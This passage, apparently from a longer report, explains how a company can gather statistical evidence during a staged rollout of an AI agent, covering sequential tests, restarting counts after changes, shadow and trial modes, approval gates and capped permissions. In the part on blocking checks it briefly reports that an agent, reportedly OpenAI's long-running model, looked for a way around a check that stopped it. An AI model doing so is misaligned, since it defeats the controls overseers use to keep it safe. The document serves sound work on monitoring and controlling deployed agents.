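For reversible failures, the company can compare the new version with a control group of the same size that runs the old one. Engineers will want to check this comparison every morning, but each check is another chance to mistake noise for a difference. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time if engineers check once will do so about 14% of the time if they check at five evenly spaced points, and about 25% of the time if they check at 20.

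Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at the video service Netflix were repeatedly running statistical tests designed to be run only once. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between identical software versions, checking the result after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons.

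Sequential tests avoid this by requiring stronger evidence, so that the risk of a false alarm stays below a fixed limit however often anyone looks. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in the 1940s. It compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses, here that both versions fail equally often and that the new one fails twice as often. With groups of equal size, the next failure comes from the new version with probability 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 2/3 under the second. The engineers keep a running score that starts at 1:

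- A failure of the new version multiplies the score by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3.
- A failure of the old version multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.
- If the score reaches 20, they stop the rollout.

If the versions are equally reliable, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The score would reach 20 with 11 failures of the new version and none of the old, or with 22 of the new and 8 of the old. Wald's full test also has a lower limit, at which the engineers stop and conclude that the rate has not doubled.

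The test detects only large differences quickly. Suppose the old version has one reversible failure per 1,000 run-hours. If the new version has ten, the score reaches 20 after about 1,200 run-hours in each group, or four days of stage 1. If the new version has two, reaching 20 takes about 18,000 run-hours per group on average, or nine weeks.

Lindon and colleagues' own sequential test compares whole distributions of measurements such as how long videos take to start. It raised no false alarms in their simulations, and in one real canary it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that kept videos from playing. The earlier method would have needed half an hour or more. They warn that tests take longer when events arrive slowly, so usage patterns may change before a test finishes. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed a sequential test for counts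 that allows for such changes. It compares each version's share of the failures, as the score above does, so a busy afternoon that affects both groups equally doesn't distort the result.

The score also assumes that failures are independent, so if one customer's unusual setup makes the agent fail five times, the engineers should count only the first. The comparison is of little use for serious failures, because both groups will normally have none.

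Checking the results repeatedly can also weaken the evidence that the agent meets its target. Suppose the company sees one serious failure by 1.1 million run-hours, the amount required with no failures, and continues to 1.8 million, the amount required with one failure. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing if the company applies only one of these requirements, but a 7.6% chance if the agent can pass by meeting either.

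### When the count starts again

The plan above requires the agent to stay the same for 22 weeks, which few companies would accept. Even at full release, a company that changes its agent every two weeks gets at most 400,000 run-hours from each version. If a version has no failures in that time, the upper bound is still 2.8 times the target, so no version's own record could show that it meets the target.

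Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest this may be too strict, because small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do. They argue that the value of old evidence depends on the reason for believing the change improved the system.

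The company could apply this idea with three rules:

1. A new model, tool, prompt or memory format restarts the count and returns the agent to stage 1.

2. A repair restarts the count for the formal target, but the agent goes back only one stage if it passes a replay of the earlier failures. Zhao and colleagues warn in their study of self-driving cars that a general trend of improvement doesn't make every update an improvement.

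3. A new check that can only block actions lets the company keep the earlier count. In a conventional system, such a check should leave the failures a subset of the earlier ones. An agent might respond to the block by looking for a way around it, as OpenAI's long-running model did, so the company should first watch how the agent behaves when the check stops it.

Testing one version after another also raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. If five versions each just miss the target and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Lonkar's method divides a single 5% risk among all the versions a company will ever test, giving about 61% of it to the first, 15% to the second and 7% to the third. Under this method, the third version would need nearly twice as many clean run-hours as the rule of three requires.

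### Restricted modes of use

The company can reduce the harm from each failure by limiting what the agent may do at first. Several proposals do this in steps. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a recommendation to move agents through replay, a sandbox, a canary and independent review before wider release. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) defines shadow, trial and production modes. In shadow mode, the system records the agent's output without delivering it. In trial mode, people review every result, and in production mode the checks are lighter.

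In a read-only or shadow trial, the agent works on real cases but can't change anything. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls this the most important discipline in introducing an agent, because it reveals missing data, fragile connections to other systems and corrections employees had been making without telling anyone. A failure does almost no harm, provided the agent can't leak what it reads.

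Evidence from a shadow trial gets weaker as a run continues, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If an agent would normally make its first change half an hour into a 20-hour run, the trial shows its real behaviour for only 2.5% of the run. After that, the agent needs a copy of the customer's systems to work on. Google describes a similar method, in which live traffic is copied to a new version and that version's answers are discarded. It warns that the copied traffic can still affect the live version if, for example, the two versions share a cache.

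*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for agents that help run online services. In its scheme, a shadow trial shows that people use a system, but only a controlled canary or similar comparison shows that it improves outcomes. Two of the 22 systems examined could make changes themselves, and neither had such a comparison to show that it improved outcomes.

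Requiring approval before consequential actions lets the agent do real work, and a refused action can reveal a dangerous tendency before that tendency does harm. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes prior approval from reviewing results afterwards and from stopping the agent only when it tries something risky, such as an irreversible operation.

Approval changes the evidence in at least two ways. First, nobody sees what a refused action would have done. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with cars, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Investigators have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, and the answer depends on their model of the situation. For an agent, the company could carry out the refused action in a sealed copy of the customer's systems.

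Second, approval is hard to sustain as the release grows. If the agent requests approval once per run-hour and each decision takes a minute, reviewers need 33 hours a week in stage 1 and 3,300 at full release, which is more than 80 full-time jobs. A clean stage 1 would then only show how the agent performs under a level of supervision that the company is unlikely to keep.

Capped permissions don't need a reviewer for each action. Lonkar lists limits on the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach, the number of tool calls and the running time. The company might let its agent mark files for deletion but not delete them, and end every run after five hours. If these limits stay in place after the release, the evidence from the limited deployment applies directly. If the company later allows 20-hour runs, it has no evidence about the last 15 hours, so lifting a cap should count as a new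 version.

The company would lose little evidence about the unrestricted agent by using restricted modes in the first three stages. Those stages produce 260,000 run-hours in total, and a full release produces as many in about nine days. But if the company lifted every restriction at the start of stage 4, half of its work would go to an agent that nobody had yet tried unrestricted. It would be safer to lift the restrictions one at a time, starting each time with 1% of the work.
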